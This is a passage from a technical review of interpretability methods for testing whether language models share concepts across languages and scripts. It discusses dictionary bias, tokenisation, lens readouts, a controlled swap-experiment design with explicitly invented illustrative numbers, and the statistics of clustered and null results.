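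The models themselves may also differ. Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya* examined a 3.35-billion-parameter model built for more than 70 languages. It classified about 76% of features as universal at layer 28 of 36, where the Haiku pattern would suggest more specialisation. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* compared five models on maths problems in six languages and found sharing at different depths in different models.

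Some studies use the same word for different quantities. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) scores each layer for "multilinguality". It makes a vector for each language by subtracting the average activation on all the other languages, then measures how much of the variation among these vectors lies along a single direction. With only two languages, A and B, the vectors would be A − B and B − A, which always lie on one line, so the score would be 100% even if the languages had nothing in common. With 21 languages, the vectors still can't all point the same way, because each is a contrast with the rest. A high score therefore indicates one dominant contrast between groups of languages, which is not what the other studies mean by sharing. The score helped predict which layers were best for steering a model into another language, but it shouldn't be used to settle where features are shared.

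### The language of the dictionary

Training an SAE only on English text doesn't reward it for learning a feature for Turkish case endings. When it later processes Turkish, it has to reconstruct those endings with features it learned from English or leave them out. Reusing English features makes Turkish look more like English than it is, while leaving the endings out makes it look as though the language model has a weaker grasp of Turkish or handles it differently.

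*Multilingual Steering by Design* tested how the languages in an SAE's training data affect steering in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. For each model, the researchers trained one set of SAEs on English Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia text in 21 languages, with the same design and number of training steps. They then used each set to steer the model into a language other than the prompt's. On Gemma, the multilingual SAEs did better on every reported measure, including how often the output was in the intended language and translation quality. The gains on Llama were smaller. Each comparison used the same language model, so the gains come from the SAEs.

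The team also tried LLaMA-Scope, a widely available set of SAEs for Llama. At every layer, its features separated the languages less well than the raw activations did, and steering with them achieved almost nothing. A lab that relied on LLaMA-Scope could wrongly conclude that Llama barely distinguishes between languages, when it was the SAEs that had lost the distinction. The researchers suspect both the English-heavy training data and the SAEs' design, but their comparison can't show how much each contributed.

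Brinkmann and colleagues also trained their SAEs mostly on English, though they checked that the SAEs could reconstruct other languages. The English-heavy training may have inflated their overlap figures, because a grammatical feature that English lacks was less likely to enter the dictionary. Their ablation is partial evidence against this. If the SAE had missed a lot of language-specific grammar, that information would have stayed in the reconstruction error, where the probes could still have used it. The probes' accuracy fell close to chance, so little of that information can have remained, assuming that the ablation kept the error in place as the translation test did.

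More training data in a language doesn't necessarily produce more features specific to that language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used SAEs trained on five European languages, with English making up 74% of the data. All five had fewer language-specific features than the languages outside the training set. The SAEs' training data may not fully explain this result. In Harrasse and colleagues' English-heavy models, English also had fewer of the high-frequency features that mark a language, even though their CLTs were trained equally on five languages. A model that treats its main language as the default may need fewer features to mark it.

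Comparing individual neurons avoids the problem because it requires no dictionary. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) looked for neurons associated with social bias and measured how many each pair of languages shared. Chinese and English shared 30.6% in a Llama model and 16.8% in an Olmo model, while Chinese and Filipino shared 12% and 6.6%. The paper infers that models encode bias more similarly in languages with plenty of training data. But if a model handles Filipino badly, the method may identify Filipino bias neurons less reliably, which would lower the measured overlap even if both languages used the same neurons.

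### Where to draw the line

Suppose a feature is active in 500 English sentences, 300 French, 150 German, 40 Arabic and 10 Chinese, out of equal samples. A rule that requires only two languages would classify it as multilingual. The entropy of its distribution across languages is about 73% of the maximum for five languages, so it would also pass a 70% threshold. But 95% of the sentences are in the Latin alphabet, so a study that checks scripts before languages would classify it as specific to Latin script. All three descriptions are accurate, but the share of features a lab counts as "universal" can vary greatly depending on which rule it uses.

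The Tiny Aya work shows how large the effect can be. At first, Cohere Labs called a feature language-specific if at least 60% of its activity was in one language. Of about 16,000 features, 941 met this threshold, and 752 of those were classed as Irish. About 645 SAE features were active on an average Irish token, compared with 143 on an English one, so Irish accounted for most of the counts for many features that other languages also used.

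The fix was to scale every language's activity to the same total. For example, a feature might fire 700 times in Irish and 100 times in each of four languages whose text activates as many features per token as English. Irish accounts for 64% of its activity, so it counts as language-specific. But Irish text activates about 4.5 times as many features per token as the other four. After the correction, its 700 firings count as roughly 156, and its share falls to 28%.

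With this correction, only 226 features (1.4%) were language-specific, and Irish and Welsh still had about half of them. Forty of the 61 languages had one or none. The 76% figure for universal features is also uncertain, because the released SAEs keep about 140 features active per token rather than the 64 used in training, and some of the extra weak features fire in many languages. Cohere Labs hadn't tested other thresholds and advises readers to trust the dominance of shared features more than the exact percentage.

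Some language-specific features will also appear by chance, since even two SAEs trained on identical data can learn different features. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how languages change, has a good control for this. It uses a crosscoder, a dictionary that learns one set of features for several languages and records how strongly each feature contributes in each language. It also trains a second crosscoder on the same data with the language labels shuffled, so any "language-specific" features that crosscoder finds must be artefacts. *ChronoLens* accepts that the real crosscoder has distinguished the languages only if the real one finds at least twice as many language-specific features as the shuffled one.

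### Does the same feature do the same job?

A model can activate the same feature in two languages without using it in the same way. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* tested this with an ordinary SAE and a second SAE trained with an extra reward for giving similar features to the same maths problem in different languages. As intended, the second SAE found more similarity at nearly every layer. The researchers then swapped the values of shared features between languages while the model ran and measured how much the output changed. The change should have been small if the features were interchangeable.

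Greater similarity didn't reliably make the features more interchangeable. In Qwen, the benefit of similarity grew through the layers, while Gemma showed none and Llama and Phi gave mixed results. High overlap can therefore result partly from how the dictionary was trained. Exchanging or ablating features is a better test of whether the model uses them, although it covers only the task and intervention strengths tested.

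Similar circuits don't prove that languages share anything. *The Same but Different* compared English and Chinese on the John-and-Mary task, where the model must work out who received the flowers. A multilingual model used the same circuit for both languages. But models trained separately on English and on Chinese also learned nearly the same circuit, though they shared no parameters or training text. Both had presumably found a good solution to the same problem. Zhou and Salhan (2025) have proposed a similar comparison for SAE features in monolingual models.

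Showing that two languages share circuits in a multilingual model requires evidence that both depend on the same components, which ablation can test. Ablation wouldn't show, however, whether learning English helped the model learn Chinese. Testing that requires changing the training data, for instance by removing all Chinese examples of the task and checking whether the circuit learned from English can solve it in Chinese.

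## How do spelling, script and tokenisation distort a trace?

To compare languages inside a model, researchers must know which inputs and outputs count as the same word. Differences in spelling, script and tokenisation can make one concept look like several, or unrelated concepts look alike.

### One word, many tokens

A word can change in many ways without changing its basic meaning:

| What changes | Example |
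|---|---|
| Case | "dog", "Dog", "DOG" |
| Leading space | "dog", " dog" |
| Accents | "café", "cafe" |
| Encoding | "é" as one character, or as "e" plus a separate accent |
| Misspelling | "dog", "dgo" |
| Romanisation | Hindi कुत्ता ("dog"), in Latin letters "kutta" or "kuta" |
| Script | Serbian "pas" ("dog"), also written "пас" |

The letter "é" has two encodings that look identical on screen. In UTF-8, the usual way of turning text into bytes, one is C3 A9 and the other is 65 CC 81. A tokeniser may split them differently unless it first converts both to one form. That conversion doesn't normally merge letters from different alphabets, so the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" remain different characters though they look the same.

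A misspelling often splits a word into several tokens. "Dog" is common enough to have its own token, but "dgo" probably isn't, so the tokeniser may break it into "d" and "go".

Some of these differences carry information that the model uses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes an attention head that attends from British spellings such as "colour" and "labour" to nearby mentions of Commonwealth countries and passes on information about those countries, perhaps to help infer a speaker's nationality. The model also represents whether a word is in capitals. So "dog" and "DOG" should share a concept, but a researcher who expects their activations to be identical will wrongly report a failure.

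### Counting tokens is not counting concepts

In the commentaries on the Jacobian lens (J-lens) by Dehaene and colleagues, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long point out that the model may have a single concept of a dog behind the separate tokens "Dog", "DOG", " dog" and "chien". It may also have concepts with no token, such as "sheepdog", or a dog that acts rather than one that is acted on. There can therefore be more or fewer active lens directions than active concepts.

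Spelling variants affect Anthropic's estimate of how many ideas Claude can represent at once. About 25 lens directions could be active together, but Dehaene and Naccache suspected that many were redundant. Further analyses found only one or two coherent ideas per layer, and about six in total. The redundancy arises because one idea can match the lens directions of several tokens. For example, the top lens tokens for one sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature for the idea of a limit included "limits", "Limit", "limit" and "lím".

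Researchers can group related tokens before counting them, but the grouping is also a judgement. When Anthropic's researchers drew an attribution graph for an arithmetic problem, they put "twent", 26 and 29 in the same node as 21 because they regarded them as approximations of a number the model was still computing. That is reasonable, but a stricter grouping rule would have produced more concepts.

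### What the first token leaves out

The easiest way to score a word that takes several tokens is to look only at the first. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, give an example where the first token reveals very little about the word. When they asked Llama 2 to translate the French "préparation" into Chinese (准备), the first token was the single byte 0xE5, because the model wrote 准 one byte at a time.

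The UTF-8 encoding of 准 is E5 87 86, and 4,096 characters begin with the byte E5, including 大 ("big") and 小 ("small"). In a model that spelled these two out in bytes, a first-token score would be the same for both, though common characters like these usually have their own tokens.

Word fragments in the Latin alphabet are ambiguous too. In the middle layers, Llama 2's top token on the same prompt was "prepar", which Zhong and colleagues count as English. It could also begin the Spanish "preparar" or the Italian "preparare". English is the most likely reading for this model, but the token alone isn't enough to confirm it.

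The usual fix is to add up the probabilities of all the tokens that could begin a correct answer, as Dumas and colleagues did in their patching experiments. They took the accepted words from BabelNet, a large multilingual dictionary. For "cat" in German, these include "Katze" and "Kater", and the starting tokens include "Kat". Adding the probabilities avoids marking a model wrong for choosing a synonym, but it favours languages with more accepted forms. Dumas and colleagues give "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" as French words for a shop. Suppose a lens detects nothing related to shops and gives every word a background probability of 0.001. French then appears three times as probable as a language with one accepted word, scoring 0.003 against 0.001.

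Adding typographical variants can make this distortion worse. A French word may have separate tokens for its capitalised form and for the form with a leading space, but Chinese has no capitals and doesn't normally put spaces between words. Short word pieces also get probability from unrelated words that start the same way, as "Kat" does from "Katalog" and "Katastrophe".

Scoring only the most probable form reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because a language with more forms still has more chances of a high score. Subtracting the probability that the same set of tokens gets on unrelated text is a better correction.

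### Scoring the whole word

Zhong and colleagues use a different repair, which multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the word:

p(word) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × …

For example, a lens might give 0xE5, the first byte of 准, a probability of 0.5, the second byte 0.02 and the third 0.9. The whole character then gets 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.009. The first-token score of 0.5 would have looked like a confident answer, even though most of that probability belonged to other characters.

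To get the second probability, the researchers feed the model the correct first token and apply the lens again at the next position. The second probability therefore comes from a different activation than the first, and by then the model has been given part of the answer. The product also tends to be lower for words with more tokens, so a word that takes one token in English and six in another language is still at a disadvantage in the other language.

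Anthropic's researchers tried to avoid pieces altogether. The J-lens could show "photosynthesis" only as "phot" and "blackmail" only as "black", so they built what they call a template lens, with one direction for each of about 12,700 common words. Claude wrote short passages that led up to a word without using it. The researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages and calculated

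t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_word − μ_all)

where μ_word is the average for that word and μ_all the average for all the words. Σ describes how activations normally vary, and multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions that vary a lot anyway. The small constant λ keeps the calculation stable.

On 126 questions with an unspoken intermediate word of one to four tokens, the J-lens did much worse as the word got longer, even when its scores were averaged over all the word's tokens. The template lens did about equally well at every length. It also allowed swaps that failed with the J-lens. When the model was asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth" didn't have this effect.

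The template lens is built from averages instead of causal effects, and it sometimes shows the final answer in early layers where the J-lens would show an intermediate step. In cross-lingual work, a template made from English passages may capture features of English text in general as well as the concept.

### How models put words back together

A tokeniser may split a word that the model later treats as a whole. Researchers call the process of rejoining the pieces detokenisation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to Elhage and colleagues, who in 2022 described early layers combining a word's tokens into a single representation of its meaning.

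*From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that models rebuild a word at its last token, in the early to middle layers, mainly with their feed-forward blocks. The evidence also suggests that a model has an inner lexicon with many more whole words than its vocabulary contains. This may help it recognise a word that is misspelled or split in an unusual way.

The depth varies between models. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) used activation patching to trace the process in Llama 2 7B to two stages within layer 1. The same two stages appeared in twelve models from eight families. The process took one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, which marks a token's position by rotating vectors inside the attention heads, and five to ten in models that learn a separate vector for each position.

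A concept trace can go wrong if it reads the wrong token position or too early a layer. At the first piece of a split word, the model hasn't yet processed the rest. Averaging over all the pieces mixes the concept with fragments. One model may also finish assembling words at a later layer than another, so two labs that both read layer 4 could disagree for this reason alone.

Busigin and Pinter also trained a probe to tell from early activations whether assembly had succeeded. Its AUROC was 0.94 to 0.97, depending on how much context it had, so it ranked a success above a failure in 94% to 97% of pairs. Such a probe could help screen test words. If a model never assembled a rare Finnish noun, the absence of the concept afterwards is weak evidence about whether Finnish and English share it.

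Models may also form shorter words while assembling longer ones. *Defragmenting Language Models* (2026) found that they tend to assemble prefixes before the full word, and many words can share a prefix. If a tokeniser split "dogmatic" into "dog", "mat" and "ic", a brief sign of "dog" in an early layer wouldn't mean that the model had represented the concept of the animal.

The J-lens probably misses most of how Claude combines tokens into words. Its readouts in the first third of Claude's layers are largely noise, and if Claude resembles the open models, it has already combined the tokens of most words by the end of those layers.

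### What the typo test measures

Anthropic compared its J-lens with the alternatives on six sets of prompts, one of which covered typos. The researchers applied the lens at one chosen position and looked for the unspoken intermediate word, which was always a single token. They counted the word as recovered if it was among the top k tokens at any layer, then combined the results for a range of k values into a score that equals 1 if the word always comes first. On typos, the J-lens beat the logit lens by what they call a "substantial" margin.

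The result also held when Nanda's team tried new prompts on Qwen 3.6 27B, so it is unlikely to depend on Anthropic's choice of misspellings or on something peculiar to Claude.

The test shows that the lens can find a word that isn't spelled correctly anywhere in the prompt, but not how the model worked out the word. In "The dgo barked at the postman", the model could guess "dog" from the barking alone. Replacing "dgo" with a random string such as "xqv" would show how much the letters contribute.

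*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) looks for the components that repair typos. It measures how unevenly each attention head spreads its attention over the preceding tokens, and compares clean prompts with misspelled ones. A large positive difference means that the head focuses on a few tokens when there is a typo, possibly to join up the pieces of the word. A large negative difference means that it spreads its attention more widely, possibly to use the context.

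A misspelled word usually has more tokens than the correct one, so an attention head that merges the tokens of any split word would also behave differently on it. A change in a head's attention therefore doesn't by itself show that the head repairs typos. Rare words that are spelled correctly but split into just as many tokens would make a good comparison.

### Latin letters on the way to other scripts

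Some models seem to spell words in Latin letters before they write them in another script. *RomanLens* (2025) applied the logit lens to models completing text in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, and found romanised pieces of the coming word in the last six or seven layers. When the models were asked for romanised output, the right tokens appeared one or two layers earlier than for the native script. *RomanLens* concludes that romanisation acts as a bridge between concepts and the final written form.

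*The Latin Substrate* (2026) found a similar pattern when models converted words directly from one script to another. In Llama 3.1 8B, it measured how often the lens's top token was a romanised piece with a probability above 0.1. For Malayalam words, this happened at a noticeable rate in the upper layers, whichever of five scripts the model was converting them into. The scripts became easy to tell apart mainly in the later layers.

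Both findings depend on the logit lens, which may favour Latin tokens for the same reasons it may favour English. The model could represent a word's sound independently of any alphabet, and the lens might show it in Latin letters because it tends to give those tokens higher scores. A feature in Claude that helps to write "jeu", the French for "game", makes this more plausible. According to the J-lens, the feature promotes "j" in Latin, Cyrillic, Japanese, Devanagari and Arabic script. French uses only Latin script, so the directions for one sound in different scripts probably overlap.

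*RomanLens* found no romanisation in Chinese, and suggests that this is because Chinese characters don't spell out sounds and the models had plenty of Chinese training data. Tokenisation may also contribute, since common Chinese characters often have their own tokens, while words in less common scripts are more likely to break into small pieces. Swapping one word's romanised direction for another's would help to show whether the model uses the Latin spelling to produce its native-script output. It does if the output changes to match the second word and a swap of the same size between unrelated words has no effect.

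### One language in two scripts

Serbian lets researchers change the script without changing the language, whereas comparing English with Russian changes both. *A Survey of Resources and Methods for Natural Language Processing of Serbian* (Marovac, Avdić and Milošević, 2023) describes Serbian as the only European language that formally has two alphabets, with speakers who use both. Converting a Serbian sentence from Latin to Cyrillic preserves its words, grammar and pronunciation, but the tokens for those words are completely different.

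*One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) uses a language written in two alphabets to test SAE features in five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It compares each sentence with the same sentence in the other alphabet and with a paraphrase that uses different words. If the features follow meaning, changing the alphabet should disturb them no more than changing the wording does, while features that follow spelling should be almost entirely different in the other alphabet. The researchers also made sure that the two versions had similar numbers of tokens, so that one wasn't split into many more pieces than the other.

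Even Serbian isn't a perfect control. Marovac and colleagues note that it differs little from Croatian and Bosnian, and Croatian uses the Latin alphabet. A model's training data therefore probably contains far more Serbian-like text in Latin letters than in Cyrillic, and the model might represent Serbian in Cyrillic less well because it was trained on less of it.

Hindi and Urdu are another useful pair. *How Transliterations Improve Crosslingual Alignment* (2024) describes them as mostly mutually intelligible, with Hindi written in Devanagari and Urdu in Arabic script. But they separate script from language less cleanly than Serbian does. They share everyday vocabulary and grammar, while Hindi borrows its formal words from Sanskrit and Urdu from Persian and Arabic (*Multi Task Deep Morphological Analyzer*, 2018). Even school mathematics terms can differ, so a test should use everyday words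 such as "kutta", which means "dog" in both.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against sharing across scripts. It finds little overlap between the neurons that models use for text in its native script and those they use for the same text in Latin letters, including for Hindi and Urdu. The paper argues that a lack of training data can't explain this, because the models can translate romanised text into English.

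The translation scores don't support that argument very well. Across four sets of results, translations from Hindi scored 0.58 to 0.76 for similarity to a reference translation when the input was in native script, but 0.14 to 0.53 when it was in Latin letters. For Urdu, the range fell from 0.47–0.73 to 0.07–0.32. The models understood some romanised text, but often much less than in native script, and poor understanding could itself reduce the overlap.

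Romanised Urdu is also a difficult case. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (2025) found that models translated it less well than Urdu in its own script, and attributed this to inconsistent spelling, ambiguous sounds and the way tokenisers break it up. Low overlap could come from any of these, as well as from the change of script. Serbian avoids most of the problem because both its alphabets have standard spellings.

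Even a small overlap between the neurons used for two scripts can matter. In Gemma 2 2B, researchers replaced the activations of neurons used for Hindi in both scripts with averages from English text. The model's perplexity on Hindi rose by a factor of about 2.2, compared with 1.04 for a control. Counting neurons can also miss a shared concept, because the direction representing it may be spread thinly over many neurons. The model may therefore arrive at the same concept from both scripts even if it reads them with mostly different neurons.

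### Same meaning or same letters?

There are two ways to check whether a direction follows meaning. One is to express the same meaning in different forms, such as "dog", "DOG" and "chien". The other is to use the same spelling with different meanings. "Pain" means "bread" in French, so a direction for bread should respond to it in a French sentence but not in an English one.

The second test has the advantage that the input can be exactly the same token in both languages, so tokenisation can't explain a difference. But the difference could come from the language of the sentence instead of the meaning of the word. Adding "bread" and "douleur", the French for "pain", separates these possibilities:

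| Word | Direction for bread | Direction for the spelling "pain" | Direction for French |
|---|---|---|---|
| English "bread" | Responds | Doesn't | Doesn't |
| French "pain" | Responds | Responds | Responds |
| English "pain" | Doesn't | Responds | Doesn't |
| French "douleur" | Doesn't | Doesn't | Responds |

A researcher who tested only the French "pain" would get a response in all three cases. The test also has to be run on late enough layers. At the input, the two uses of "pain" have the same vector, and the model can distinguish them only after attention has brought in the surrounding words. A response to spelling in the first few layers is therefore no evidence against a shared concept in later layers.

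False friends also make lens readouts ambiguous. If "pain" appears in the readout partway through a French story, it could be the French word for bread or the English word for suffering. Nearby entries such as "baguette" or "hurt" may help a reader decide, but a program that sorts tokens by language has no reliable way to classify it.

Cognates, which are related words that look alike, can make a direction pass the first test even when it doesn't represent a shared concept. "Animal" is spelled the same in English and French, so a direction that responds only to those six letters will respond in both languages. Lucie 7B, a model trained on a balance of English and French, sometimes gave English answers a higher probability than French ones, unlike the other balanced models. Zhong and colleagues suspect this happened because some of the English words were also French.

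They took more care with Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, and chose 166 sets of words written with different characters in the two languages. Dumas and colleagues' rule against shared first tokens has a similar effect. These precautions remove many cognates, but they also limit the results to words that look less alike than translations often do.

Names are a harder problem. "Paris" is spelled the same in English and French, and even the Russian "Париж" partly respells the sound. If models pass through a Latin spelling or a representation of sound, they can link a name across two scripts without using any knowledge of the city. Ordinary nouns with unrelated forms, such as "dog", "chien" and "пас", are better evidence of a shared meaning.

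## What would a well-controlled cross-lingual experiment look like?

The illustrative experiment below combines the controls described so far, which come from many different studies. All its results are invented. It tests whether a direction found in English also carries the concept "spider" in French, Chinese and Serbian, with Serbian written in both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets.

### Choosing the questions

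Anthropic's question about the legs of the animal that spins webs, with "spider" swapped for "ant", is the obvious prompt but doesn't suit this claim very well. If the model answers in digits, the right answer is "6" in every language, so a direction that only made "6" more likely would pass the test in all of them. Asking for number words doesn't help in French, where "six" is spelled the same as in English.

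Running the swap the other way avoids both problems. The prompt describes a dog, as in "The number of legs on the animal that barks is", and follows a few worked examples showing that the answer should be a word. Swapping "dog" for "spider" should change "four" to "eight", which is "huit" in French, 八 in Chinese and "osam" or "осам" in Serbian. Few familiar animals have eight legs, so a swap that merely disrupts the model is unlikely to produce that answer by accident.

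A result for "spider" alone might be peculiar to that word, so the design adds cat, bear, monkey, magpie and bread. Each of the six concepts has ten prompts, which vary the clue, the question and the concept that the swap replaces. The design follows Körner and colleagues in pairing concepts only if their translations have no word in common in any language. This gives 60 prompts, each in five versions, counting English and the two Serbian scripts.

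Native speakers then check the translations. In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested whether sparse autoencoder features labelled with a topic respond to that topic in English, Russian and Serbian. Claude wrote the paraphrases, and two native speakers per language judged whether each one kept the original meaning and read naturally. They accepted 96% of the English paraphrases unchanged, 91% of the Russian ones and 71% of the Serbian ones. Most corrections changed only one to three words, and Karne found no robust difference in the main results between corrected and accepted sentences. But a study without this check would have compared good English with worse Serbian. The Latin-script Serbian version needs no translator, because a program can convert it exactly from Cyrillic.

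The speakers should also list every acceptable answer before anyone runs the model. In the dataset that Körner and colleagues used, the only accepted English translation of the French "femme" was "wife", so "woman" counted as an error.

### Keeping the questions the model can answer

If a swap fails in Serbian, the model may be unable to answer the question in Serbian at all. The researchers therefore run each question without any intervention, along with a matching question about the concept they will swap in. For a swap between "dog" and "spider", the model has to give the correct number of legs for both animals in every language version.

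Suppose the researchers write 120 candidate questions. The model passes 116 in English, 108 in French, 106 in Chinese, 94 in Serbian Latin and 79 in Serbian Cyrillic, but only 71 in all five. The researchers then draw ten questions per concept at random from those 71.

This filter makes the comparison between languages fair, but the results will overstate how well concepts transfer in general. The filter removes questions that the model can answer in Latin script but not in Cyrillic, and those are probably the ones where a shared concept is most likely to be missing. Filtering each language separately would keep more questions, but a gap between French and Serbian could then come from differences between the questions. The best compromise is to use the common set for the main test, publish the pass counts, and report the discarded questions separately.

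The researchers shouldn't also discard questions on which the *English* swap fails. The English success rate measures how well the method works before any change of language, and discarding those questions would inflate it.

### Fixing the direction before the test

To find the "spider" direction, the researchers record activations on English prompts that imply a spider in different ways. They average the activations and subtract the average over all the concepts. They don't use any of these prompts in the test, because a direction fitted to the test prompts might capture a phrase those prompts share.

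Tuning the layers and strength of the swap requires a third set of prompts, about other concepts, in all five versions. Tuning in English alone could favour a depth at which the model has assembled English words from their tokens but not yet Serbian ones. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an online tool for reading and swapping concepts in open models, comes with a warning that swaps on smaller models easily overshoot and work better over fewer layers.

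Even with this tuning, English keeps an advantage because the direction comes from English text. Karne selected features that responded to both the English and the Russian version of a sentence, which similarly favoured those two languages over Serbian, but without favouring either Serbian script. In this design, too, the fairest comparison is between the two scripts.

### Six conditions

| Condition | What the researchers do | Result if the claim is true | Rival explanation it tests |
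|---|---|---|---|
| Real swap | Swap "dog" for "spider" | "Eight" in the prompt's language | The direction only correlates with spiders |
| Sham swap | Push equally hard from "violin" towards "Tuesday" | Still "four" | Any push of this size gives "eight" |
| Unrelated concept | Swap "dog" for "teapot" | Rarely "eight" | The model says "eight" whenever it loses "dog" |
| Answer swap | Swap "four" for "eight" | Takes effect only in later layers | The "spider" direction already contains "eight" |
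| False friend | Swap "dog" for "Spider", the sports car | Rarely "eight" | The direction follows the spelling |
| Randomised network | Refit the direction and read it on French passages | No higher for passages about spiders | The texts share names or numbers |

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a comparison much like the sham. Claude had to name an item from a category, and swapping lens directions put the new item among its top five answers in 88% of trials. When Anthropic's researchers made swaps of the same size using only the part of each concept's representation outside the lens directions, 5% succeeded.

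The false-friend condition is most useful in French. The English words "chat", "ours", "singe", "pie" and "pain" are spelled the same as the French words for cat, bear, monkey, magpie and bread. If a direction followed spelling instead of meaning, swapping in the English "chat" could make the model answer a French question as if it were about a cat.

A randomised network is more useful for checking the readout than for testing swaps, because it can't answer questions and a failed swap would show little. If the "spider" direction separates French passages about spiders from other French passages even in a random network, the spider passages probably share some surface feature with the English ones.

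A direction could pass all six tests even if the model doesn't normally use it, because a patch can act through dormant or parallel pathways, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) warns. To check, the researchers can remove the "spider" direction from prompts that actually describe a spider. If the model still answers "huit", it can reach that answer without the direction.

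### Sixty prompts are not sixty observations

Suppose the experiment gives these numbers of successes, out of ten prompts per concept:

| Concept swapped in | French, real swap | French, sham | Serbian Cyrillic, real swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Cat | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Bread | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Bear | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Monkey | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Magpie | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 40 of 60 | 5 of 60 | 33 of 60 |

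In French, the real swap succeeded 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 54% to 77%) and the sham swap 8% of the time (4% to 18%). The intervals use Wilson's method, which suits proportions from small samples.

The more familiar formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is less reliable here. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested it on simulated data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (CLT is the central limit theorem). With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. If the sham had never worked in 60 trials, it would give an interval from 0% to 0%, while Wilson's would run from 0% to 6%.

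But both methods assume 60 independent trials, and the table shows that they weren't independent. "Spider" worked every time and "magpie" hardly ever, so once the researchers know how one magpie prompt turned out, they can largely predict the rest. Treating repeated measurements of one thing as independent is called pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives the standard formula for its cost:

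design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of prompts per concept and ρ is the correlation between prompts about the same concept. For the French results ρ is about 0.33, so the design effect is 1 + 0.33 × 9 ≈ 4, and the 60 prompts carry about as much information as 15 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would carry exactly as much information as 6 independent prompts.

Writing more prompts for each concept barely helps. Using 100 prompts per concept instead of 10 would give 600 prompts, equivalent to about 18 independent ones. Spreading the original 60 over 20 concepts, with three prompts each, would make them equivalent to about 36.

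A simple way to account for the clustering is to calculate one success rate per concept and treat the six rates as the data. Their average is still 67%, with a standard deviation of 31 points. The standard error is 31 ÷ √6, or about 12.6 points. With only six values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from 34% to 99%, nearly three times as wide as the Wilson interval. The gap between the real swap and the sham is 58 points, with an interval from 26 to 91. This interval excludes zero, so the main finding holds, but the researchers know the size of the effect only roughly.

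Translations add another layer of clustering. Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) analysed a maths test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Clustering by question gave a standard error 1.88 times as large as treating all 2,500 versions as independent. Pooling this experiment's four foreign-language versions into "240 trials" would ignore this clustering.

Six concepts are also too few for the usual corrections. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 clusters for clustered standard errors. With fewer clusters, these standard errors tend to be too small. In simulations with few clusters, Bowyer and colleagues got accurate intervals only from a Bayesian model that estimates how much the clusters differ. A real study should use such a model or, better, test 50 concepts. If the claim concerned only spiders, the ten spider prompts would be the relevant sample, but the result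 would not be evidence about cats.

### When is "no difference" a finding?

The swap succeeded 40 times in French and 33 times in Serbian Cyrillic. In a concept-by-concept comparison, French did better by an average of 12 points, with a 95% interval from 9 points worse to 32 points better. The gap is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.20), but this doesn't show that the direction works equally well in both languages, because the data are also compatible with Cyrillic doing 32 points worse.

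*Making 'null effects' informative*, a guide to statistics for clinical research, explains that no test can confirm a difference of exactly zero. A test can only show that the difference is too small to matter, which requires someone to decide how large a difference would matter. In studies of back pain, for instance, researchers often use 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, because patients begin to feel slightly better at roughly that amount of change.

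This threshold is the equivalence margin. For the swap experiment, 15 points would be defensible, since Anthropic's two-hop swaps differed by 16 points between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes the usual procedure of two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap as large as +15 points and the other to rule out one as large as −15. Both succeed at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −15 and +15 points.

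Here the 90% interval runs from −4 to +28 points, so the experiment shows neither a difference nor equivalence. If the two languages were truly equal and concepts varied as much as they do in the table, testing about 16 concepts would give an 80% chance of showing equivalence.

A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the margin. *That's just like, your opinion, man*, a psychology study of whether repetition makes opinions seem truer, treats such effects as too small to matter. Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results. Otherwise, they could look at the interval above and declare equivalence by setting the margin at 30 points.

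### Searching the layers

A model may have 30 layers or more, and a researcher who tries the swap at each one can report the best. If the swap did nothing and the layers were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.79

Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the true figure is lower but still far above 5%. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes the brain-scan result that inspired its title to this mistake.

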